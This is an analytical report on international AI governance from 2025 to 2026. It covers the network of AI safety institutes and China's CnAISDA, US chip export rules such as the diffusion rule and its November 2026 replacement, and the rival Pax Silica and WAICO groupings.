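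Agent testing was so new that the institutes cared more about improving their methods than about the scores. They noticed, though, that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

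The members did not contribute equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading them also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation for the third exercise and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Membership gave Kenya some say over what the tests covered, but its recorded work does not show that it could repeat them on its own.

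### A new name and a narrower purpose

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The United States stayed in the network and hosted the meeting, but CAISI (2026) said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

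The members met in Seoul in July 2026, just after finishing their first shared guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests of language models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide's advice on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full abilities and keeping proper records. The guide is for independent testers, who can use it whether or not their government belongs to the network. The members planned to work next on guidance for testing agents. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues still counted only three published joint exercises.

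The network had kept all ten members through a change of American government, but it now produced mainly technical advice and had no power to make a developer act on a bad result.

### China's counterpart

China presented its own institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, interprets this as a bid for inclusion after the network had left China out.

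CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), the founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two founders, CAICT and CCID, are research bodies with ties to China's industry ministry. CnAISDA's best-known figures are the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan. Yao and Xue have both warned publicly about catastrophic AI risk.

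Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports. They conclude that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to test models itself, though several of its members do. In mid-2025 it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

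Outsiders doubt CnAISDA's authority partly because of these limits and partly because its relationship with the government is unclear. Fu said CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry backed it. The same researchers later reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, had confirmed the government's backing. This makes it more likely that CnAISDA can speak for China, but does not give it the power to demand anything from a Chinese developer.

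CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a private meeting in Shanghai on testing, safety standards and international cooperation. More than 70 people attended, including visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and officials from foreign embassies. Yao told them that safety depended on open methods, shared standards and tests that others could repeat. Experts from four of the network's members discussed the issues it works on with Chinese colleagues, but without a formal commitment to work together.

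Chinese leaders have also begun to speak more directly about these risks. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by the American AI safety organisation MIRI, quotes President Xi Jinping saying in July 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership. This is plausible because several people behind CnAISDA advise the government, but public speeches cannot confirm it.

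### What Chinese developers disclose

At the Seoul summit, AI companies from several countries promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, publish their plans for managing risks, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made similar promises through a domestic industry alliance. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed these promises in July 2025.

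By October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers. This fits Anthropic's figures, which show that few Chinese labs had published safety test results. Western companies had a mixed record. In 2026 IAPS reported that several Seoul signatories, which it did not name, had still not published the safety plans they had promised, and that companies varied in how open they were to outside testing.

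Research institutes have published more. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, released a detailed framework for managing frontier risks and tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese testers had given little attention, such as deception by AI systems and help with biological or chemical weapons. At CnAISDA's meeting in July 2026, a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a way of grading how mature safety practices are, and Yao described Tsinghua's progress in automating safety tests.

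Tests by these institutes give the public some information about models already in use, but not about what a company tested before release or whether a bad result would have delayed it.

### The case for keeping China out

Some tests are dangerous to share, because checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may require questions and answers that would also be useful to a weapon maker. Leaked questions can also ruin a test, because developers can train their models on them. Canada's institute therefore recommends openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold biological, chemical and cyber datasets and details of how to bypass a model's safeguards.

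CnAISDA's membership gives foreign governments another reason to be cautious. One member, CCID, does some work for China's military industry. In March 2025 the United States put another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to listed foreign organisations. If the network shared a test dataset with CnAISDA, the dataset could reach the Chinese army.

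This supports withholding some material from China, but not necessarily excluding it from all of the network's work. The network has published its joint methods and its guide, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses Inspect, the British institute's testing software. When the United States launched the network, it also announced a separate task force, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, to test models for nuclear, biological and cyber dangers. Members of the network may share sensitive methods privately, but they could keep doing so in smaller groups if China joined the less sensitive work.

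The evidence on the network's speed is mixed. The members completed three joint tests by the end of 2025, which is respectable for a new organisation. But their first guide came 20 months after the launch, and the United States, which led the first test, dropped out of the next two. Including China might have slowed the work further, because its rules on generative AI mainly concern politically sensitive content, and the members would have had to agree on what counts as harm. It could also have driven the United States out of the network, since many American politicians oppose technical cooperation with China.

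### The case for letting China in

Letting China into the network would add the only other country with labs near the frontier. But members can already test many Chinese models without China's permission, because anyone can download them. They lack access to unreleased models and to reports of accidents inside the labs. CnAISDA could not provide either, because it has no authority over the companies. Chinese membership would therefore bring in another group of testers, but not the developers.

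Those testers would still be useful. If small differences in method can change a result, governments need to compare their methods before they can rely on each other's tests. An agreement in which Chinese regulators checked Chinese labs and American regulators checked American ones would depend on such comparisons. The network's ten members have practised comparing methods through it, but none has done so with CnAISDA in a joint exercise.

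Supporters of inclusion also expect it to strengthen Chinese officials and experts who care about safety. The best evidence for this comes from Singer and colleagues, who describe how meetings abroad, especially Bletchley, gave a small group of Chinese experts the model for an institute and a reason to create one. The 17 companies' promises also closely followed those made in Seoul, though the Chinese government had not signed the ministers' statement there.

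But exclusion may have helped these experts too. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and being left out of the network gave it a reason to create a body that could ask to join. If no invitation comes, the government may lose interest. So far, foreign contact has had a clearer effect on China's institutions and official language than on what its companies publish.

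The network could test the case for including China with little effort by asking the Shanghai AI Laboratory to repeat the network's first joint test on the same downloadable model, using methods that are already public. If the results differed, the two sides would learn how far they were from being able to rely on each other's work. The Entity List does not forbid non-commercial contact even with listed organisations, but AI Frontiers predicts that the listing of the Beijing academy will discourage such exchanges.

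## Ranking countries for access to AI chips: the 2025 US diffusion rule and after

In January 2025, two months after the network of safety institutes first met, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It ranked countries for access to AI chips and would have limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. It put Kenya and Singapore, both members of the network, below the top group. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and has since relied on separate deals and narrower limits. These changes offer some evidence on whether restrictions drive non-aligned states to Chinese systems.

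### Three groups of countries

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the government wanted to keep powerful AI from hostile states and make sure "the world's AI runs on American rails". Earlier controls had concentrated on China and a few other countries. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that chips were increasingly reaching China through third countries, so officials decided to reduce the number of spare chips everywhere else.

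The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. In the rule, BIS (2025) named 18 partners whose companies could buy chips for use at home almost without limit: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and 11 other Western European countries. Officials would normally refuse to license sales to Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, or to their companies anywhere in the world.

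Every other country was in a middle group whose chip purchases were limited. This group included India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and every Latin American country not under embargo. It also included Poland and the Baltic states, which are American allies in NATO. CSIS infers that being an ally was not enough to avoid the limit, and that the United States also considered how well each country enforced its own export controls.

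The rule also covered AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, and officials would normally have refused it for users based outside the United States and its 18 partners. Weights published for anyone to download were exempt. The threshold for control also rose with the ability of the best published model, so the release of a stronger open model would have freed some closed models from control.

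### What a middle-group country could buy

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, scores about 15,800. Each middle-group country could buy 790 million TPP on ordinary licences between 2025 and 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. CSIS estimated their cost at roughly $1.25 billion.

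There were several ways to get more:

| Route | Limit up to the end of 2027 | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP per country | 99,800 |
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year | 1,700 a year |
| Approved national operator | 5,064 million TPP per company in each country | 319,900 |
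| Approved operator from the United States or a partner country | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-group country | Depends on the company |

If Poland had given no assurances and none of its companies had won approval, it could have bought 49,900 H100s on ordinary licences. Ten separate Polish buyers could have added 51,000 by placing the largest permitted small orders for three years, because small orders did not count towards the national limit. That would have brought the total to about 101,000.

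If Poland had given assurances, one Polish company had become an approved operator, and an American cloud company owning the equivalent of a million H100s had placed 7% of them in Poland, the total would have been about 541,000. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for approved operators did not count towards a country's limit either. So the national limit mattered much less than which companies the United States approved. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed told clients that approval would give a company more than six times the computing power otherwise available to its whole country.

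CSIS warns that the limits would have shrunk as chips improved, since 50,000 H100s equal only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The number of chips would have fallen, but by BIS's measure their total computing power would have stayed the same. A country with a fixed allowance would still have fallen behind the 18 partners, which could have bought as many of the new chips as they wanted.

Even so, the limit would not have affected every country soon. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, expected his country to use less than 10% of its limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning*.

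### Conditions for a trusted data centre

An approved operator had to meet security standards like those the US government requires for its own sensitive data. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system that brought guards within 15 minutes. Operators had to report twice a year on where their chips were. A company from the middle group of countries also had to list its customers and show that it could verify that its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

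The operator also had to end its dependence on advanced Chinese AI chips and networking equipment, cut any ties with the Chinese military, and bar people who had worked for the Chinese government from entering data centres unescorted. CSIS points out that complying would have been expensive for companies that had built their networks with cheap Chinese hardware.

Operators also had to meet political conditions. They needed a credible plan for respecting human rights, could not let their chips support censorship or unlawful surveillance, and needed permission to train the most powerful closed models outside the United States and partner countries. A middle-group operator's approval depended on an arrangement between its government and the US government, and the operator could lose its status if either withdrew.

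Companies from middle-group countries therefore had something like an accession path, with written conditions and an application procedure. Their governments could double their country's limit by giving assurances, but BIS published no conditions for joining the 18 partners. For states, the framework was a closed bloc with a lower tier of access for the middle group.

### Objections, and the cancellation in May 2025

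Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group. In their *Joint Statement*, European Commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament also complained that putting EU countries in different groups divided a single market in which companies are supposed to operate on equal terms.

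The Polish government asked Washington for an explanation. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reports that Standerski did not expect the limits to stop AI development in the short term but worried about their later effects. BIS had said that a three-year plan would make supplies predictable, but Standerski thought the plan showed how arbitrary American decisions could be.

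Companies argued that the limits would help China. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* warned that customers in the middle group would doubt they could buy enough American computing power and would turn to Chinese suppliers. Polish industry experts made a similar prediction, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Nvidia also opposed the rule, but it and Microsoft both stood to lose sales, so their forecasts are weak evidence that countries would switch.

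CSIS expected the rule to hurt Malaysia most. Malaysia's data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, much of it for Chinese tenants. Oracle's planned investment of $6.5 billion there would probably have broken the 7% limit. But the rule would have made buying chips easier for some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, which until then had needed a licence for every purchase.

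On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration cancelled the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries "downgraded" to a second tier. BIS promised a replacement and, the same day, warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, a Chinese alternative to American chips.

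### Deals, exports and sales to China

The administration then negotiated with governments one at a time. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi that month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge AI campus using American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion. That is more than the whole country could have bought on ordinary licences under the diffusion rule, even if it had given assurances.

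The United States also sought supplies from South-East Asia. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* reports that Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam in October 2025, with terms meant to secure minerals for chips and data centres. That December, the United States also began Pax Silica, its supply-chain grouping.

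The administration wanted other countries to buy the whole American AI stack. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer complete packages, and the government promotes the ones it selects. The government invited proposals from April to June 2026 and promised decisions within 60 days of a complete application (Federal Register, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also announced loans and other financing for developing countries that import American AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies* reports.

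Meanwhile the US government relaxed one of its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more memory. Chinese officials initially held up imports, partly to protect demand for domestic chips. China evidently continued to pursue self-reliance even when the United States allowed some sales.

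### The limits of November 2026

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries, as Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly done.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. This threshold is about 760 H100s, and BIS adds together data centres that work as a single network. The change is large, since CSIS reported forecasts that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, enough to power several hundred thousand H100s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

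BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared the chips would end up in China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian start-up, for example, can therefore still rent chips from an American cloud company, but a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to buy its own.

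Before the new rule appeared, the Commerce Department denied that it would bring back the diffusion rule, according to Tom's Hardware (*US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). Most countries in the middle group no longer face the old rule's limits. Poland, for example, has no national limit and needs no licence for its purchases. But the new control on rented computing is stricter than the old one, which mainly covered training the most powerful models and let Chinese companies rent chips to run them.

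The United States did not ask China for safety measures in return for access to AI chips. It could still offer export licences in exchange for such measures, but China would be bargaining to regain access it had already lost.

### Access to American models

Foreign customers learned in June 2026 that they could lose access to American models as well as chips. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a Commerce Department order led the company to switch them off. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). If so, a limit based on nationality was a strange remedy, since an American criminal could use the same methods.

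Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would refuse the models even to its closest economic partners. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Access began to return the next day.

The government kept some influence over later releases. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the White House was deciding which companies and agencies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that it approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC report. OpenAI had already limited access to GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

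The November rule removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights, including its threshold. That reduces formal restrictions, but it leaves hospitals and banks in allied countries with no published test of which models their governments can count on.

### When countries chose Chinese systems

The diffusion rule itself can show little about the claim that restriction drives countries to Chinese systems. It existed for four months and its limits never took effect, so any country that reacted was reacting to what it expected. Choices by Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya cover a longer period:

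| Date | Choice | American restriction at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Kenya signs a deal with Huawei for a national data centre at Konza | None on AI chips |
| December 2023 | G42 says it is phasing out Chinese hardware | The Emirates need licences for advanced chips |
| May 2025 | A Malaysian deputy minister announces a project with Huawei AI servers, and her office withdraws the statement a day later | Diffusion rule cancelled six days earlier; no licence needed |
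| September 2025 | Emirati researchers release K2 Think, built on the Chinese company Alibaba's open Qwen model | Licences needed, but the campus deal is in place |

Malaysia's announcement doesn't fit the claim well, because Malaysian companies could buy American chips freely at the time. The threat of limits earlier that year may have encouraged Malaysia to look for a second supplier. But Malaysia's quick withdrawal of the announcement suggests that American pressure discouraged this, since Washington had just warned companies against using Huawei's chips.

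Malaysia then cooperated with the United States. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to send American AI chips out of the country, and in October it signed its trade agreement. The United States imposed its licence requirement anyway, sixteen months after the permits were introduced. If Malaysian buyers now turn to Huawei, that will be stronger evidence for the claim than anything that happened in 2025.

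US chip restrictions appear to have moved the United Arab Emirates away from China. The United States controlled chips that the Emirati AI company G42 badly wanted, and made clear that G42's use of Chinese hardware was an obstacle to getting them. G42's chief executive said the company could not work with both sides, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Nordhaus's theory of clubs helps explain this, since G42 faced a penalty for staying out and a large, credible reward for joining. A country with less money and no offer of an American deal would face only the penalty.

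Kenya chose Huawei years before the United States restricted AI chips. The Konza project came with Chinese loans, and Huawei was already an established supplier of African telephone networks. Like many non-aligned states, Kenya buys from both sides, and it has also welcomed American companies. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion plan for a geothermal-powered data centre there.

### Separating restriction from other causes

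Use of Chinese models has grown in countries with very different access to American technology. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. These downloads came from all over the world, including the United States.

Microsoft's January 2026 report on AI adoption is more useful because it compares countries. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters where few people can afford a subscription. Microsoft also pointed to DeepSeek's promotion through companies such as Huawei. No American rule prevented most Africans from using ChatGPT, so price and existing business ties explain DeepSeek's heavier use in Africa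 better than American restrictions do.

The same report gives the claim some support elsewhere. DeepSeek's estimated share was 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, where the leading American companies do not offer their chatbots, compared with 11% to 14% in several African countries. Many people use a Chinese service when they cannot get an American one. But Belarus and Cuba also have close political ties with China, and being unable to use a chatbot is different from having to wait for a chip licence.

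Finance probably matters more for data centres than for models. A government that cannot borrow enough to buy American equipment may choose a Chinese supplier that brings a loan, even if the United States would license the sale. The American finance programmes that Kratsios announced are meant to address this problem. They also make future comparisons harder, because a country might return to American suppliers for the money rather than because Washington had relaxed a rule.

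To isolate the effect of chip restrictions, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar countries before and after the United States restricts only some of them. The diffusion rule nearly created this comparison inside the EU, where ten members were in the top group and 17 in the middle group. They shared a market, and all could download the same models. But the limits never took effect, and they would hardly have affected Poland in the first year.

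The November 2026 rule allows a better comparison: researchers could compare Brazil, which now needs licences, with Chile, which does not. Suppose that over two years Chinese chips' share of new AI capacity rose from 5% to 15% in Brazil and from 5% to 12% in Chile. Seven of Brazil's ten percentage points would probably have come anyway, through lower prices or better Chinese chips, and the restriction would explain about three.

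The choice of countries makes even this comparison imperfect. The United States picked the five because it suspected that chips were reaching China through them, so they may already have had closer ties with Chinese companies. Comparing changes over time, and not just levels, reduces this problem. Researchers could also compare companies within Malaysia, where American companies are exempt and local ones are not.

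### Few chips to export, but free models

Defenders of the controls reply that China makes too few AI chips for other countries to switch to them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most of them inside China. The diffusion rule's ordinary limit for a single middle-group country was about 50,000 H100s, a quarter of that estimate, and the H100 is faster than Huawei's chips.

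Huawei's position was still weak in late 2026. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI found that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more power for the same work. While this shortage lasts, any chips Huawei exports reduce the supply available to Chinese labs.

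This reply is strong for the next few years, but not permanently. Small exports can also matter politically. A few thousand Huawei chips would barely change China's share of the world market, but they could run a small country's public services and tie it to Huawei's software for years.

The reply does not apply to models, which spread without Chinese chips. K2 Think's developers worked in a country with some of the best access to American chips outside the 18 partners, but they still started from a Chinese model because it was good and free. CSIS predicted in early 2025 that limits on the middle group of countries would encourage open models, since the diffusion rule exempted published weights. It also thought these countries might build a modest AI stack of their own to avoid depending on the United States or China.

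The June 2026 shutdown gave them another reason. A government that has downloaded Qwen or DeepSeek can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing does. But that government also becomes responsible for the model's safety, because the developer can no longer withdraw the copy or repair its safeguards. A bloc that wanted these governments to adopt common precautions would have to persuade them, since withholding chips would not take away the models they already have.

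## Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

By the summer of 2026, the United States and China were both recruiting members for new international AI groups. The American group, Pax Silica, deals with the supply of minerals, chips and AI systems. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) offers training and technical help, mainly to developing countries. Neither seems to require its members to address catastrophic AI risk. Competition between them could still hinder safety work if countries have to choose a side.

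### What Pax Silica's members signed

Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. There were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten signatories that joined at a Washington summit in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama.

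In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and work together on everything from minerals to frontier models. They also want to counter unfair pricing and cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access" to the full AI stack for trusted partners. The declaration is not binding and contains no quotas, deadlines or penalties. The signatories do not name China, but they object to overcapacity and dumping, which Western governments often accuse China of. On safety, they say only that trustworthy AI systems are essential to their security and prosperity.

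The declaration also sets out no process for joining. Canada attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, but was still outside the group after the June summit. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative overall but notes that critics find its membership inconsistent for this reason. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have joined, and none of them is a democracy.

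Pax Silica is therefore only partly the coalition Amodei proposed. It includes the supply-chain cooperation he wanted, but not his common safety rules or his condition on AI-powered repression. It is still an AI bloc. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the United States wants to move its partners towards export controls and away from adversaries' minerals, chips and models.

The rewards for members are modest so far and include the chance to take part in shared AI investment projects. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that American officials promised $50 million in foreign assistance and a training programme with Stanford University. They also announced Pax Pass, a platform to speed up trade in AI supplies by confirming where goods come from. It will start with a trial in Panama's ports. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree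 to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the United States will pay for and monitor its commitments, including a proposed $250 million fund. At the chip prices underlying the diffusion rule's limits, that sum would buy about 10,000 H100s.

Many signatories cared more about American models. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July at which unnamed participants said that governments wanted reassurance after the United States held back Fable 5. A promise to "endeavor" gives those governments little reassurance.

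In November 2026 a smaller group went further when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), they agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and set up five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, investment hubs and infrastructure. They set up none on AI safety and accepted no treaty obligations. The Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, did not sign.

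According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, the Emirates proposed a system to show where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The same information could later help inspectors check compliance with a safety agreement that limits large training runs. But the system would cover only American chips, and China would have little reason to trust a system built to enforce controls against it.

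### The statement that 35 countries signed

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and hope to export their AI stack together. They also want to ease cross-border investment and expand access to compute and to both open and closed models.

Signatories of the Pax Silica AI declaration say they support rules that encourage innovation and investment, but they do not promise to avoid compulsory testing or licences. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) overstates this when it summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". A government can sign and keep strict safety rules. Italy, for example, signed the declaration, according to Decode39, and remains subject to the EU's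 AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world.

The statement may still influence countries that have not written rules, since opponents of a safety law could argue that the law breaks a promise to the United States. However, the State Department has not ruled out all cooperation on risk. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration opposes frameworks from international bodies but officials still discuss some harms with allies.

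### What China has built

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai. He warned of an emerging AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and shared open models among the benefits WAICO offers. Chinese officials described the organisation as a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*.

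Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African countries among the founders. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

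China ratified the agreement in November. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would now work to get the organisation running. This suggests that WAICO had barely begun to operate.

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO has a treaty and a headquarters, but its members do not necessarily have safety duties. The ministry says the organisation is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but its account does not mention any requirement to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors.

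China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years at the launch. If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year on average. That could matter to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not give a country an AI industry.

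Participants in the July discussion were sceptical of WAICO. Some said it was for show and that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models. They also complained that few African countries had joined, but ten of the 29 founders are African. The benefit from open models may not last, since Reuters reported that the Chinese government was considering restricting foreign access to some of the country's best models.

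China says more about risk in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the day Li proposed the organisation. One of the plan's 13 points calls for risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, a system for testing them, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. These steps would help with catastrophic risk if governments took them jointly, but the plan is not binding and does not assign the work to anyone. A later plan, which China's economic planning agency released in July 2026, covers eight areas of AI cooperation, including security governance.

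| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonbinding declaration | Treaty, ratified by China |
| Members | 25 signatories in August 2026 | 38 founding members in November 2026, by China's count |
| Seat | None; the US State Department coordinates it | Shanghai |
| Way in | No conditions or decision rule in the declaration | China invites all countries but has announced no conditions |
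| What members receive | Investment projects, some training, faster shipping, a promise to try to share the AI stack | Training, joint research, open models |
| What members must give up | Some dependence on untrusted suppliers, and perhaps the right to join WAICO | No demands announced |
| Known members of both | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |
| Binding rules on catastrophic AI risk | None | None announced |

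### Kazakhstan and the demand to choose

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Kazakhstan as the only country to have joined both.

Its decision alarmed American officials. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. It warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first.

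American officials reasonably worry that members of Pax Silica, who may tell each other where their supply chains are weak, will be less open if one of them also works closely with China. The nuclear suppliers likewise shared less when their relations worsened. Kazakhstan also has minerals that both sides want, and the US government hopes to deny China resources for advanced AI.

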